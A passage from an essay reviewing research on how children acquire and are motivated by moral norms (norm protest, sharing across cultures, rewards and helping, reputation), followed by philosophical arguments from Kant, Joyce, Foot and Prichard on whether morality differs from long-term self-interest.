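A rule with no purpose makes a cleaner test, because no child could adopt it for its benefits. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught German children games with invented names such as "daxing". In one version, an adult showed that daxing meant using a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet named Max then announced that he would dax, and tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult had presented both actions as equally acceptable, and Max said only that he would show the child something. The researchers tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds, each twice in each condition.

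The researchers counted protests in normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", separately from plain instructions like "Take the stick!" The three-year-olds used normative language more often when Max had made a mistake. Their *t* value, the average difference between the conditions divided by its standard error, was 3.3. With 24 children, a value above about 2.1 would rarely arise by chance. The two-year-olds' value was only 1.1, but when they also counted plain instructions, the researchers found that both age groups protested more when Max had made a mistake.

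In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds learned to put blocks through holes in a wall, using a two-coloured block as a die to decide when a player could do so. Max always built with the blocks, but the children protested more if he had said he was going to dax than if he had said he was going to build (*t* = 4.7 for normative language and 7.4 for protests of either kind). Twenty-four two-year-olds, who played a simpler version, also protested more when Max had said he would dax (*t* = 2.6), but they didn't use enough normative language to analyse.

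By age three, children treat a rule as binding even if an adult has only just taught it to them and it benefits nobody. They also understand that it applies only to those who are playing. Some of the children who stayed silent may have noticed the mistakes too, because those who had been reluctant to correct Max during a warm-up also protested less in the games.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so these studies are only limited evidence of how children come to understand norms. Someone who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, but she hasn't wronged anybody. The children might have been correcting Max's use of a word, as they would if he called a dog a cat. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also question how much this procedure can reveal about early normative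 understanding. Vaish and Tomasello describe a later experiment that answers part of the objection, since it produced the same results when the puppet showed which game he was playing through his behaviour rather than his words.

Rakoczy and colleagues suggest, to reconcile their findings with Piaget's, that young children may know a rule is binding before they realise that it could have been different. Yet three-year-olds have some grasp of this, since they can follow a change in what people have agreed, at least in pretend play. Vaish and Tomasello report that children of this age accepted a wooden block as pretend soap in one game and as a pretend sandwich in another, and objected when a puppet tried to eat the block during the soap game.

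A child who protests by telling a puppet how to play gives up nothing, though, so she might still break a rule that requires her to give up something she wants.

### Sharing as the neighbours do

House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, studied a rule that requires a greater sacrifice. They tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, including Los Angeles and the Aka hunter-gatherers of Central Africa, and 120 adults in five of them. In one game, players chose between one piece of food for themselves and one piece each for themselves and a partner, so sharing took nothing from them. In the other, they chose between one piece each and two pieces for themselves, so sharing meant giving up a piece. Everyone also played with no partner present, to measure how often people chose "one each" when it helped nobody. The table shows the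 percentage who chose "one each".

| | Sharing is free | Sharing costs one piece |
|---|---|---|
| Children, partner present | 60 | 34 |
| Children, no partner | 51 | 22 |
| Adults, partner present | 73 | 57 |
| Adults, no partner | 43 | 33 |

Children in all six societies shared more often as they got older if sharing took nothing away from them, and this increase was much the same everywhere. Sharing that meant giving something up declined in every society as children approached middle childhood. After that the societies diverged, as children began to act more like the adults around them.

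*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether norms were responsible by giving the costly choice to 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies. This time the partner was absent and anonymous. Before choosing, each participant watched a video of a local adult talking about the options. Depending on the version, she said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, said the reverse, or said that both were OK. Adult participants saw only the last version.

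About 54 per cent of the American adults shared, compared with 20 per cent of the Shuar in Ecuador and 20 per cent of the Hadza in Tanzania. Adults were more likely to share if other people in their society thought generosity was the correct rule, even after the researchers allowed for each person's own opinion. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight, and did so reliably from about ten.

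In six of the societies, the researchers divided the children among the three videos. Their estimates imply that, compared with the neutral message, the generous one more than quadrupled the odds of sharing and the selfish one cut them by nearly two thirds. Children responded reliably to the generous message by age four in Berlin and Phoenix, and by age six to eight in the other four societies.

Children who followed the generous message gave up a reward, so this is better evidence than the puppet experiments that children will take on a rule even when it leaves them worse off. The selfish message is weaker evidence, because children who obeyed it also got more. House and colleagues suspect that the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix were just doing what they thought adults wanted, since they obeyed the video but, without it, didn't yet share as local adults did.

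Children may also know a norm for years before they follow it. According to Vaish and Tomasello, children of three and four say they should share equally but tend to keep more for themselves, and they don't reject a split that gives them more than someone else until they are seven or eight. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in seven societies. Objections to getting less than another child appeared in all seven by middle childhood, but objections to getting more varied between societies and so seem to depend more on local custom.

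Three-year-olds readily adopt rules they don't understand when little is at stake. But children start to follow local sharing rules that require them to give something up at about the age when Piaget's marble players were learning what rules are for. This is a problem for the claim that children take on rules before they know the reasons. House and colleagues measured choices, so it remains unclear how much a ten-year-old understands about the ways generosity could benefit her.

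### Hitting when an adult allows it

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and other social domain theorists deny that young children simply accept the local code. They ask children whether breaking a rule would still be wrong if an adult allowed it or if local custom were different. Preschool children typically say that a boy could then wear a dress, but that hitting an innocent child would still be wrong. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, report that children of three and four usually condemn hitting even when no rule forbids it or adults allow it, and explain that hitting causes harm.

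The child's answer in the interview is a serious objection to the idea that children adopt moral rules before they know the reasons. She knows a good reason, and it concerns the victim rather than any benefit to herself or her group. Respect for authority couldn't produce her answer, since the adult has said that hitting is fine, and fear of punishment is unlikely to explain it for the same reason. If a three-year-old can judge that an adult's permission is mistaken, she must have some standard besides the code her elders hand down.

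If children judge rules by the harm they do, that would also help to explain moral change, because they would have grounds to object to rules their elders accept. Dahl and Srinivasan observe that theories in which children absorb their elders' values have not typically tried to explain why new generations reject some of those values. For example, societies that once accepted slavery now prohibit it, and that change required some people to object while slavery was still accepted.

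Children's behaviour also supports the distinction. In an experiment that Vaish and Tomasello describe, three-year-olds protested more when a member of their own group broke a conventional rule than when an outsider did, but they protested equally against both when the rule was moral.

A defender of the claim can reply that the objection confuses a rule's function with the child's motive. The girl refuses to hit because it hurts the other child, but children who don't hit may keep more friends, so the rule could still benefit her in ways she doesn't understand. This reply saves the claim as stated but gives up its account of how she acquired the rule. If she condemns hitting because she cares about the victim, then that concern, rather than the rule, benefits her over her life, and she may not have got it from any code.

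The children may instead have internalised the rule before anyone interviews them. Dahl and Srinivasan note that infants hit others increasingly often by their first birthday, and that their families respond with strong disapproval. A three-year-old has therefore been corrected for about two years, presumably often with the explanation that hitting hurts. It would then be unsurprising that she rejects the adult's permission to hit.

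Children treat rules against harm differently from the other rules their parents enforce. They readily agree that an adult could suspend table manners or rules about clothes. Vaish and Tomasello suggest that conventional norms rest on conformity alone, while moral norms combine conformity with the sympathy and sense of equality that toddlers already have. If so, children may get much of their moral code by copying, but they don't depend on copying for the rules against hurting people.

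### Whether everyone separates morality from convention

Other critics doubt that people in every society draw Turiel's distinction. In *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller described interviews with Hindus in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in India. The Hindus condemned a widow who regularly ate fish, and said it would be wrong to change the rule even if most people wanted to. Most Americans would see the rule as no more than a local custom. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Hindus believed the fish would do harm by arousing the widow and leading her to offend her dead husband's spirit. On that interpretation, the two groups share a concern about harm but disagree about the facts.

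Judgements about harm can also depend on custom. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked people about a ship's officer who whipped a drunken sailor. Many more accepted the whipping if it took place three hundred years ago, when it was legal and common, than if it took place today. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people condemn harm even when local rules permit it, though the sailor, unlike the innocent child in Turiel's interviews, had done something wrong.

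The dispute is unresolved, but the example of unprovoked hitting is fairly secure. According to Dahl and Srinivasan, most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, though they differ over using force to defend their honour or on an authority's orders. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* notes that most societies prohibit killing and assault but vary widely in how much harm they tolerate, especially against women and outsiders. Children may see for themselves that hitting hurts and learn from their community whom they are allowed to hit.

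Paying for a bun is a mixed case. A child has to learn about prices, and that a bun on a shelf belongs to the baker until somebody buys it. But Vaish and Tomasello report that three-year-olds protest when one puppet threatens to take or throw away another's possession, whereas two-year-olds protest only when the possession is their own. The traveller was four when her father told her to wait. She probably had no idea how honesty would benefit her, but she could have understood that the bun was not yet hers.

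## What moves children to act morally: concern, reputation or reward

A four-year-old who knows that a bun belongs to the baker may leave it alone because she cares about the baker, because people are watching, or because her father will buy it for her if she waits. In a shop, these motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so psychologists try to separate them by adding or removing rewards and onlookers.

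If children behave well for gain, they should behave better when they are rewarded or watched. If they act out of concern for others, they should help even without a reward or an audience. Good conduct might also be a strategy that evolved by natural selection, without children knowing what it is for. In that case, children would start out caring about people and only later work out how their conduct affects their own prospects.

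Accounts based on concern and on a built-in strategy therefore predict the same behaviour in toddlers. They differ over what function toddlers' concern for others serves, and experiments on motives can provide only indirect evidence about that.

### Rewarding toddlers for helping

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 36 German children aged about 20 months. An experimenter sat at a desk, dropped things such as a pen or a ball of paper, and tried unsuccessfully to reach them. She gave 12 of the children a cube each time they handed the object back, telling them "For this, you get a cube." The cubes worked a machine that jingled. She thanked and praised another 12, and took the object from the remaining 12 without a word.

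Once a child had helped five times, the cubes and the praise stopped. The experimenter went on dropping things, giving each child nine more chances to help. This time a musical toy stood in the opposite corner, and the child had to leave it to help. Children who had received neither cubes nor praise helped in 89 per cent of these trials, and children who had received praise helped in 81 per cent. Those who had received cubes helped in only 53 per cent, significantly less than either other group.

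Warneken and Tomasello concluded that toddlers help because they want to, and that a reward can weaken this motive by turning help into a means of getting something else. But the children who had received cubes may have helped less simply because they were annoyed that the rewards had stopped. The children whom the experimenter had ignored are better evidence of concern, because after helping her five times for nothing, they still left an attractive toy to help her again. In all the groups, most of the help came before she had turned to the child or named the object.

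However, the 89 per cent figure applies to willing helpers, because the later trials included only children who had already helped five times. Another 18 children dropped out earlier. Eight wouldn't leave their parent's side, five moved about freely but never helped, and five helped too rarely. Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might be useful for children with little inclination to help.

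Rewards also reduced later generosity in slightly older children. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) studied 96 children and rewarded some of them for dividing things equally. Those children were afterwards less willing to give up something of their own than children who had received praise or no response.

Rewards can still increase helping while they last. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after hearing that they would get something for it. The gain hypothesis predicts this result, which is compatible with the others because they concern what children do once the rewards have stopped. Among the 20-month-olds, cubes made no difference even while the experimenter was handing them out, but there was little room for improvement, since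 children took about six trials to help five times with or without cubes.

### Help that nobody sees

The experiment with the cubes doesn't rule out a desire for approval. The children's parents were in the room, and the experimenter could see who helped her, so a child might have hoped for approval even from a woman who had ignored her. But toddlers also help when approval is unlikely. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that they help whether or not anyone else is present and whether or not the recipient thanks them. They also help an adult who is facing away and doesn't know she needs help.

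Vaish and Tomasello describe studies that measured two-year-olds' physiological arousal while someone needed help. The results suggest that the children wanted to see the person helped and didn't mind who did it, whereas children trying to earn credit would have wanted to be the ones who helped.

Encouragement may still contribute to children's earliest helping. Vaish and Tomasello report that praise increases helping at 13 or 14 months, when children first begin to help, but has no effect a few months later. A toddler who helps for the sake of helping at 20 months may therefore have started partly because of encouragement.

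Toddlers' concern is also selective. Before age two, children help people who have helped them more than people who were unhelpful. This is consistent with reciprocity, although a child can like someone who has been kind to her without expecting any further benefit. In *The roots of human altruism* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello argue that infants of 14 to 18 months very probably help without any concern for reciprocation or reputation, and that these considerations become important as children deal with a wider range of people. This is the order one would expect from a built-in strategy.

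### Being watched at five

Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, asked when children begin to behave better in front of an audience. They gave 96 children aged about five a sheet each to fill with stickers. The experimenter said that a second sheet beside it was for another child who would come later.

Half the children were one star sticker short and could complete their own sheet only by taking a star from the other child's. The rest had a spare star, which they could keep or put on the other child's sheet. The experimenter left the room while each child decided. In each task, half the children were then alone, and half had another child watching from a metre and a half away. The watcher was the same sex, about a year older, and from a different group at the same day-care centre. Each child played three times.

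Children stole in 24 per cent of trials when alone and in 4 per cent when watched. They gave away the spare star in 11 per cent of trials when alone and in 28 per cent when watched. The difference in stealing was statistically significant (*p* = .02), but the difference in giving was not (*p* = .07). Both tests were lenient because they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the *p* values.

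The watcher couldn't punish anybody, and the children didn't know who would receive the other sheet, so the best explanation is that they cared what the watcher thought of them. Engelmann and colleagues also tested 14 chimpanzees, who could deprive another chimpanzee of food or help her get it. The chimpanzees behaved much the same whether they were alone or a high-ranking male was watching.

Even when they were alone, the children passed up three out of four chances to steal. Fear of being caught could explain this without any concern for the other child or internalised norm, because the experimenter was about to come back and could see a stolen star on the thief's own sheet. The children were easier to catch than the traveller at the café. Their reluctance to give away a spare star when alone also suggests that concern for an absent stranger wasn't a strong motive for most of them.

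Some evidence suggests that reputation matters to children before they are five. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds were more generous after seeing images of eyes, although in interviews children don't express concern about their reputations until they are about eight. In an experiment described in *Being honest won't pay*, five-year-olds kept most of their stickers and then exaggerated to other children how many they had given away. Yet five-year-olds don't predict that other people will lie for the sake of their reputations, while seven-year-olds begin to. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* reports that by eight, children are more generous when generosity could affect whether they are chosen for a later game.

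Children therefore protect their reputations some years before they can explain what they are doing. This fits the idea that children follow a strategy without understanding it, but it doesn't show that the strategy is innate. By the age of five, a child has seen many times how people react when she grabs things or shares them. She may have learned from those reactions how to behave around others, much as she learned to speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

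### Knowing the fair share and keeping more

Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, tried to find out why young children endorse equal sharing but keep more for themselves. At a museum in Boston, they gave four scented stickers each to children aged three to eight. Some of the 102 children in the first study could give any number of their stickers to a child who would visit later, and then said how many another child in the same position should give. The others said how many they themselves should give, and guessed how many another child had actually given. In a second study, 59 other children predicted how many they would give if they had the chance. The table shows the average answers.

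| Stickers out of four | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually gave | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| Predicted they would give | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| Said they should give | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Said another child should give | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| Guessed another child had given | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |

The younger children said that they should give about half, so they didn't think that they were exempt from the rule. They didn't expect others to be stingy either. Children of the same age predicted that they themselves would keep more than half, so the younger children didn't seem to intend to share and then give in to temptation. Smith and colleagues also tested self-control, for example by asking children to say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun. Older children did better, but once the researchers allowed for age, self-control didn't predict how much a child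 shared.

The researchers concluded that three-year-olds know the norm and that children give it more weight as they grow older. The reasons children gave for their choices support this. Among those whose answers the researchers could classify, 20 per cent of the youngest group appealed to fairness or kindness, compared with 81 per cent of the oldest. However, the children gave these reasons after dividing the stickers, and they would naturally choose reasons that fit what they had just done, such as fairness if they had given away half or wanting the stickers if they had kept them all.

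These results fit the gain hypothesis in one respect, since young children shared little when sharing left them with less. But a child who was trying to look generous would hardly tell an adult that she planned to keep most of the stickers. The three- and four-year-olds seem to have been selfish without being strategic. The seven- and eight-year-olds' choices are harder to interpret because the experimenter could see them choose. They may have cared more than the younger children about fairness, or about what the experimenter would think of them.

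### The happy victimiser

Young children also don't necessarily expect a wrongdoer to feel bad, even when they know the act was wrong. Psychologists show children a series of pictures in which, for example, one child steals from another, and then ask whether this was all right and how the thief feels. Children of about four to six, known as happy victimisers, typically say that stealing is wrong but that the thief is happy because he got what he wanted. *Explaining Happy Victimizing in Adulthood* (Minnameier, 2020) reports that about half of the children still gave this combination of answers when researchers asked how they would feel in the thief's place.

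The usual explanation is that young children have moral knowledge but lack moral motivation, which develops later. Minnameier objects that adults often respond the same way. He also finds the idea of a separate moral motivation confused, because someone who chooses between her own benefit and another person's is already making a moral judgement.

For Minnameier, a moral rule solves a problem such as the prisoner's dilemma, and it works only if people can enforce it. Affection and respect may be enough to do so. In the café game, cooperation becomes the better choice if a defector loses more than one point's worth of affection. Minnameier thinks children first discover this when they fight over toys. Grabbing leaves everyone worse off, so they learn to respect each other's possessions, and angry or friendly reactions keep the rule in force. He argues that where nobody can enforce such a rule,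 people may legitimately look after themselves and feel good about it.

His evidence comes from 481 German undergraduates, who chose how to play a single prisoner's dilemma and then explained how they felt about their choice. Among students of economics and business, 55 per cent defected and felt good or fairly good about it, compared with 31 per cent of trainee teachers who weren't studying economics. Some of these defectors, whom Minnameier calls strategic moralists, said they would have preferred to cooperate but thought the game made it unwise. The trainee teachers cooperated more when the researchers called the game the "Community Game" (80 per cent) than when they called it the "Wall Street Game" (63 per cent), but the name made almost no difference to the economics and business students.

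This is a good reason not to infer bad motives from defection in a laboratory game, since a player who expects her partner to defect may be protecting herself. But it doesn't explain the children's answers very well. The victim in the pictures hasn't threatened to take anything, so the thief can't claim self-defence. The children also accept the rule against stealing, and never say that it lapses when nobody can enforce it.

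Children who say a wrongdoer will feel happy may just be answering the question literally. A thief who has what he wanted and has met no reproach may well be happy, and a child can predict this without wanting to be like him. When children harm someone themselves, their feelings are more mixed. Vaish and Tomasello report that many preschoolers show signs of guilt or shame after breaking another person's toy, and that children do more to repair accidental harm when they caused it. The happy victimiser findings are therefore better evidence of how children expect wrongdoers to feel than of what moves children to act.

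### Caring about the people one needs

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that natural selection made people care about each other because they depended on each other. As Vaish and Tomasello summarise this interdependence hypothesis, early humans began to rely on foraging together a few hundred thousand years ago, so each had a direct interest in keeping good partners alive and well. People also avoided partners who cheated, so those who felt sympathy for their partners and shared the food in a way that satisfied everyone did better than those who didn't. Later, perhaps two hundred thousand years ago, competition between groups extended these attitudes from partners to the whole group, and people began to follow and enforce its norms.

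The mechanism differs from reciprocity because the helper doesn't need the other person to repay her. Suppose a forager's partner is ill and needs three of her meals to recover. If foraging with him will bring her five more meals than foraging with a replacement, she gains two meals by feeding him. He only has to go foraging with her again, which he wants to do anyway. But if a replacement would be nearly as good, and keeping him brings her only one extra meal, she loses two by feeding him.

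Concern of this kind therefore develops most easily when partners are hard to replace. This is in some tension with the partner-choice explanation of fairness, which works best when people can easily find new partners. A group whose members are all easy to replace may divide its catch equally but neglect its sick. Tomasello can reply that real groups fell between these extremes, but the balance between sympathy and fairness would then depend on how large and mobile the groups were.

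On this account, a sympathetic person still wants her partner to recover for his own sake. She doesn't have to keep track of meals, and she may keep caring for him after he becomes useless to her.

Children's behaviour provides some support. Vaish and Tomasello point out that in most experiments on sharing, as in the Boston study, children divide a windfall. Three-year-olds are more likely to divide rewards equally if they worked together for them than if they worked separately or were given them. In another experiment, children aged three and a half kept working on a joint task until their partner got his reward, even though they already had their own. Children as young as 18 months try to bring back a partner who stops taking part in a joint activity, and toddlers do so even when they could finish the task alone.

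This last result counts against the idea that children regard partners as tools, but it isn't direct evidence about early foragers. A three-year-old may share after joint work because she thinks her partner has earned half, or because adults have often told her to share when she plays with others. These more ordinary explanations predict, as the interdependence hypothesis does, that working together will increase sharing. Toddlers also help adults they have just met, whose survival makes no difference to theirs. Tomasello could reply that the people an ancestral toddler met were nearly always people she depended on.

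### Whether babies prefer helpers

If partner choice shaped human motives, people might be able to tell good partners from bad ones very early in life. J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to show this in 2007. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes how babies of 6 and 10 months watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. Another puppet pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the helper and the hinderer, both age groups tended to reach for the helper.

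Other researchers suggested that the babies merely liked to see the climber bounce, which it did at the top of the hill after the helper had pushed it up. Hamlin defended the social interpretation with further experiments. But failed replications made it increasingly doubtful that infants reliably prefer helpers. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the test with animated films and detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, had already failed twice to repeat a related result, in which 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that helped another open a box.

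The most important evidence now comes from *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a study that many laboratories ran to a common plan. Lucca and colleagues concluded that their results count against an infants' preference for helpers in the hill scenario. They suggest that the effect is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or doesn't exist.

The question isn't completely closed. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* (2026) found that babies of that age looked longer at a helper in a different scenario involving a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, since a baby who reaches makes a single choice between two puppets. But a baby may look longer at a puppet without wanting it as a partner. For now, the 2007 result can't support the claim that babies are born judging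 people by how they treat others. The evidence that toddlers help without reward doesn't depend on that result.

### What the order of development can show

The age at which a behaviour appears can rule out some explanations of it. A 20-month-old who picks up a pen that someone has dropped is very unlikely to be protecting her reputation. To do that deliberately, she would have to think about what the other person thinks of her, and Engelmann and colleagues say that children first manage this at about five. Her motive must be simpler, and concern for the other person is a good candidate. This counts against the view that children begin by calculating their own advantage and acquire moral motives only through reward and punishment.

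Children do not simply move from concern to calculation, however. They help readily before they are two, but most don't share windfalls equally until they are seven or eight. The difference probably depends on what they have to give up. A child who fetches a pen loses a few seconds with a toy, while a child who shares her stickers loses them for good. Early concern for others is real but weak, and when generosity requires a lasting sacrifice, selfishness comes first. Concern for reputation develops over the same years as fair sharing, so it could be part of the reason older children share.

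The age at which children start helping is much weaker evidence about why helping evolved. Natural selection can favour traits that appear late, such as adult teeth, and a trait that appears early may be a by-product of something else. Toddlers might help strangers because they enjoy joining in with adults, and they might enjoy that because it helps them learn. Helping would then have spread even if it had never brought them favours in return. Toddlers would help just as readily if selection had instead favoured concern for others because it kept partners alive. To tell these histories apart, researchers would need to know how caring affected the lives of the people who cared, and they can't learn that from the age at which children first help.

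## Arguments that morality and self-interest differ in kind

Philosophers in the older tradition can accept that moral conduct benefits the person who acts morally and still deny that morality is long-term strategy. Some argue from the motives of moral people, and others from the authority of moral demands or from what justifies them. Critics of the evolutionary models add that these models omit most of what makes people moral.

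### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He does this because honesty is good for trade. He has no special affection for his customers and doesn't care whether honesty is right. Kant held that such conduct is correct but has no moral worth, and his argument can be applied to strategy in general.

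1. An act has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right.
2. Someone who follows a rule only for the sake of his long-term interest does not follow it because it is right.
3. So if people follow moral rules only for the sake of their long-term interest, their conduct has no moral worth.

The first premise is plausible because the shopkeeper's honesty depends on where he works. He gains from honesty only if his customers are likely enough to come back. If he moved his shop to a railway station, he would have a reason to overcharge nearly everyone, although his motives would be the same.

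But Kant's version of the premise is too strict. He also denied moral worth to people who help others out of sympathy, so the traveller who pays because she feels for the owner would get no more moral credit than the shopkeeper. In *The evolution of morality*, the philosopher Neil Levy (not the Levy who criticised the bargaining models) recalls Michael Stocker's objection that a friend who visits you in hospital only out of duty seems worse than one who comes out of concern for you. The premise therefore has to count acting for another person's sake as a moral motive too. The shopkeeper still lacks a moral motive, and Neil Levy agrees that someone who acts only in her long-term interest is not, strictly speaking, acting morally.

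The best reply is that a moral code can be good strategy even if the people who follow it don't share the shopkeeper's motives. The traveller may follow a rule that spread because it was advantageous and still pay for the owner's sake. The argument therefore doesn't count against the function reading.

Kant's argument defeats the motive reading as an account of people at their best, but it can't show that anybody reaches that standard. Kant admitted that we can never be certain anyone has acted purely from duty, and some experiments suggest that many people resemble the shopkeeper. *Mysteries of morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2009) describes studies in which the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked participants to assign a pleasant task and an unpleasant one to themselves and another person, either by choosing or by flipping a coin. Afterwards, nearly all of them said that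 flipping the coin was the right thing to do, and about half had flipped it. Yet around 90 per cent gave themselves the pleasant task, whether or not they had flipped the coin. A fair coin would have given it to only about half of those who flipped, so many of them must have ignored the result. But not everyone behaves like this, and it is hard to attribute the shopkeeper's motive to toddlers who leave a toy to help a stranger for no reward.

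The argument is also a problem for the justification reading. If people ought to be honest because honesty is to their advantage, then the shopkeeper is honest for the right reason and should get full credit. Anyone who is sure that he deserves none has a reason to doubt that advantage makes honesty right, though a defender of the reading could accept that the shopkeeper is admirable.

### Demands that do not lapse

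Kant called demands that depend on a person's aims hypothetical imperatives, and demands that hold whatever her aims are categorical imperatives. "You should catch the early train" is hypothetical, so a friend who says it will take it back when he learns that she isn't going anywhere. "You should pay for your lunch" is categorical, and he won't take it back when he learns that she gains nothing by paying.

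*Joyce Against Morality and Categorical Reasons* (2018) describes the philosopher Richard Joyce's view that moral duties would have to apply to a person regardless of her interests, preferences and goals, and give her reasons that are just as independent of them. Joyce denies that such reasons exist, and concludes that moral claims are never true. People who believe in moral duties can still accept his account of what a duty would have to be, and use it to argue against the claim that duties are good strategy.

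1. A moral duty holds whatever a person's interests, preferences and goals are.
2. It gives her a reason to obey that doesn't depend on them either.
3. Reasons of long-term interest do depend on them.
4. So moral duties are not demands of long-term interest.

A defender of the universal version of the strategic claim might answer that the best maxims serve every agent's long-term interest, so the moral demand never lapses in practice. But morality and self-interest could always agree and still be different things. If honesty stopped being beneficial, the strategic reason for it would disappear, but most people think the duty would remain.

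Philippa Foot made the most important reply in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). She agreed that people can't escape a moral "should" by showing that the act doesn't serve their interests or desires, but pointed out that etiquette works the same way. Under its rules, people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and this applies even to someone who has good reasons to ignore the rule or doesn't care about etiquette. Similarly, a club's rules still apply to a member who is resigning tomorrow.

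Hardly anyone thinks that etiquette gives a person a reason to obey if she doesn't care about it. Its demands are unconditional in form, as morality's are, so if morality does give her such a reason, the form of its demands can't be why. Foot found no argument that moral considerations necessarily give everyone a reason to act. A man who admits that his conduct is immoral and doesn't care may be wicked, but he need not be irrational, because he may not be defeating any purpose of his own. Foot concluded that moral judgements have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than statements about etiquette do.

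Foot's reply undermines the second premise, but it gives little support to the view that morality is long-term strategy. She thought that people can care directly about justice, liberty and the suffering of others, like volunteers in a cause, so the reasons she called "hypothetical" need not be selfish. On her view the traveller has a reason to pay if she cares about the owner, whether or not caring about him does her any good. Etiquette also shows that the first premise is sound, because a rule of etiquette can apply to people whom it doesn't benefit. In the same way, "you should pay" does not mean "paying is in your long-term interest". Foot herself later gave up the view that moral reasons depend on what a person happens to want.

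The authority of morality goes beyond this unconditional form. According to Adams (2007), in *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce calls this authority "practical clout", which makes moral judgements both inescapable and authoritative, whatever a person's ends. Etiquette is inescapable in Foot's sense but lacks this authority. *Question authority* (2010) defends moral facts without clout, while accepting most of Joyce's other claims about moral attitudes and practices. If that is right, moral duties can be real even if some people have no reason to care about them.

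The argument from authority therefore defeats the justification reading as an account of what people mean when they call something a duty, but not as an account of what reasons people really have. A defender can say that people credit morality with an authority it lacks, and that long-term interest is the best substitute available. Joyce comes close to this position in *The Myth of Morality*, where he suggests that people might keep morality as a useful fiction after they stop believing in it.

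The view that moral codes function as long-term strategy survives this argument fairly well. Joyce holds that natural selection gave people a moral sense because it strengthened their motivation and helped them to coordinate. A demand that seems inescapable can keep someone following a useful rule even when she can't see its use, so people may have benefited from believing that morality has nothing to do with advantage.

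Neil Levy offers a different account of how such a belief could have evolved. He starts from Trivers's suggestion that people deceive themselves about their own goodness because this makes them better at deceiving others. A person needs the idea of helping others for their own sake before she can believe that she does it. People could then use that idea to criticise themselves, much as feathers first kept animals warm and later let them fly. Levy admits that this is speculative, but in support he points out that over the past two centuries many people have extended their moral concern to other races and to strangers overseas. This happened too fast for genetic change, and he attributes it to argument. People who had only a tendency to help those who might help them back would have had no basis for such arguments.

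The motive reading is not at issue here. People could believe that a demand is unconditional and still obey it only out of fear.

### Whether gain is the right kind of reason

Suppose the traveller asks why she ought to pay. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), the philosopher H. A. Prichard argued that no answer could give her what she wants. Telling her that paying will benefit her may make her want to pay, but it doesn't show that she ought to. Telling her that the owner fed her and is waiting for his money gives her a moral reason, but she was asking why moral reasons should move her, so this answer assumes what she questioned.

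A similar mistake is easier to see outside morality. If a walker asks whether a bridge is safe, it does not answer her question to say that she will enjoy the walk more if she believes it is. That might be an excellent reason to want the belief, but it is not evidence that the bridge is safe. Prichard thought philosophers had been answering moral questions in this way since Plato, who tried to prove that justice benefits even a man whose ring makes him invisible. Prichard advised anyone who doubted whether she ought to pay to look more carefully at the facts of the case. He thought she would then see directly that she ought to, without deriving it from anything else.

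If Prichard is right, the justification reading fails, however reliably honesty benefits people. The other two readings are unaffected.

One reply separates the reasons for having a rule from the reasons for acting under it. A chess player may not move her rook diagonally because the rules forbid it, and chess has that rule because it helps make a good game. Similarly, "the owner is waiting for his money" may explain why the traveller ought to pay, while long-term advantage explains why it makes sense for people to have a rule of paying. This meets the charge of changing the subject, because the appeal to gain is now an answer to a different question from the traveller's. But anyone who makes this reply must give up the claim that the traveller's own gain obliges her to pay on this occasion.

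Gerald Hull, in *How Can Morality Be In My Interest?*, defends the appeal to interest in another way. He observes that if an interest is whatever moves a person to do one thing rather than another, then anyone who does what is right must have moral interests. But such an interest, like the satisfaction Gintis thinks people get from doing right, gives no reason to do right to anyone who lacks it. In the traveller's case, appealing to it restates her moral reason as an interest, and Prichard could say that this assumes what she was asking about.

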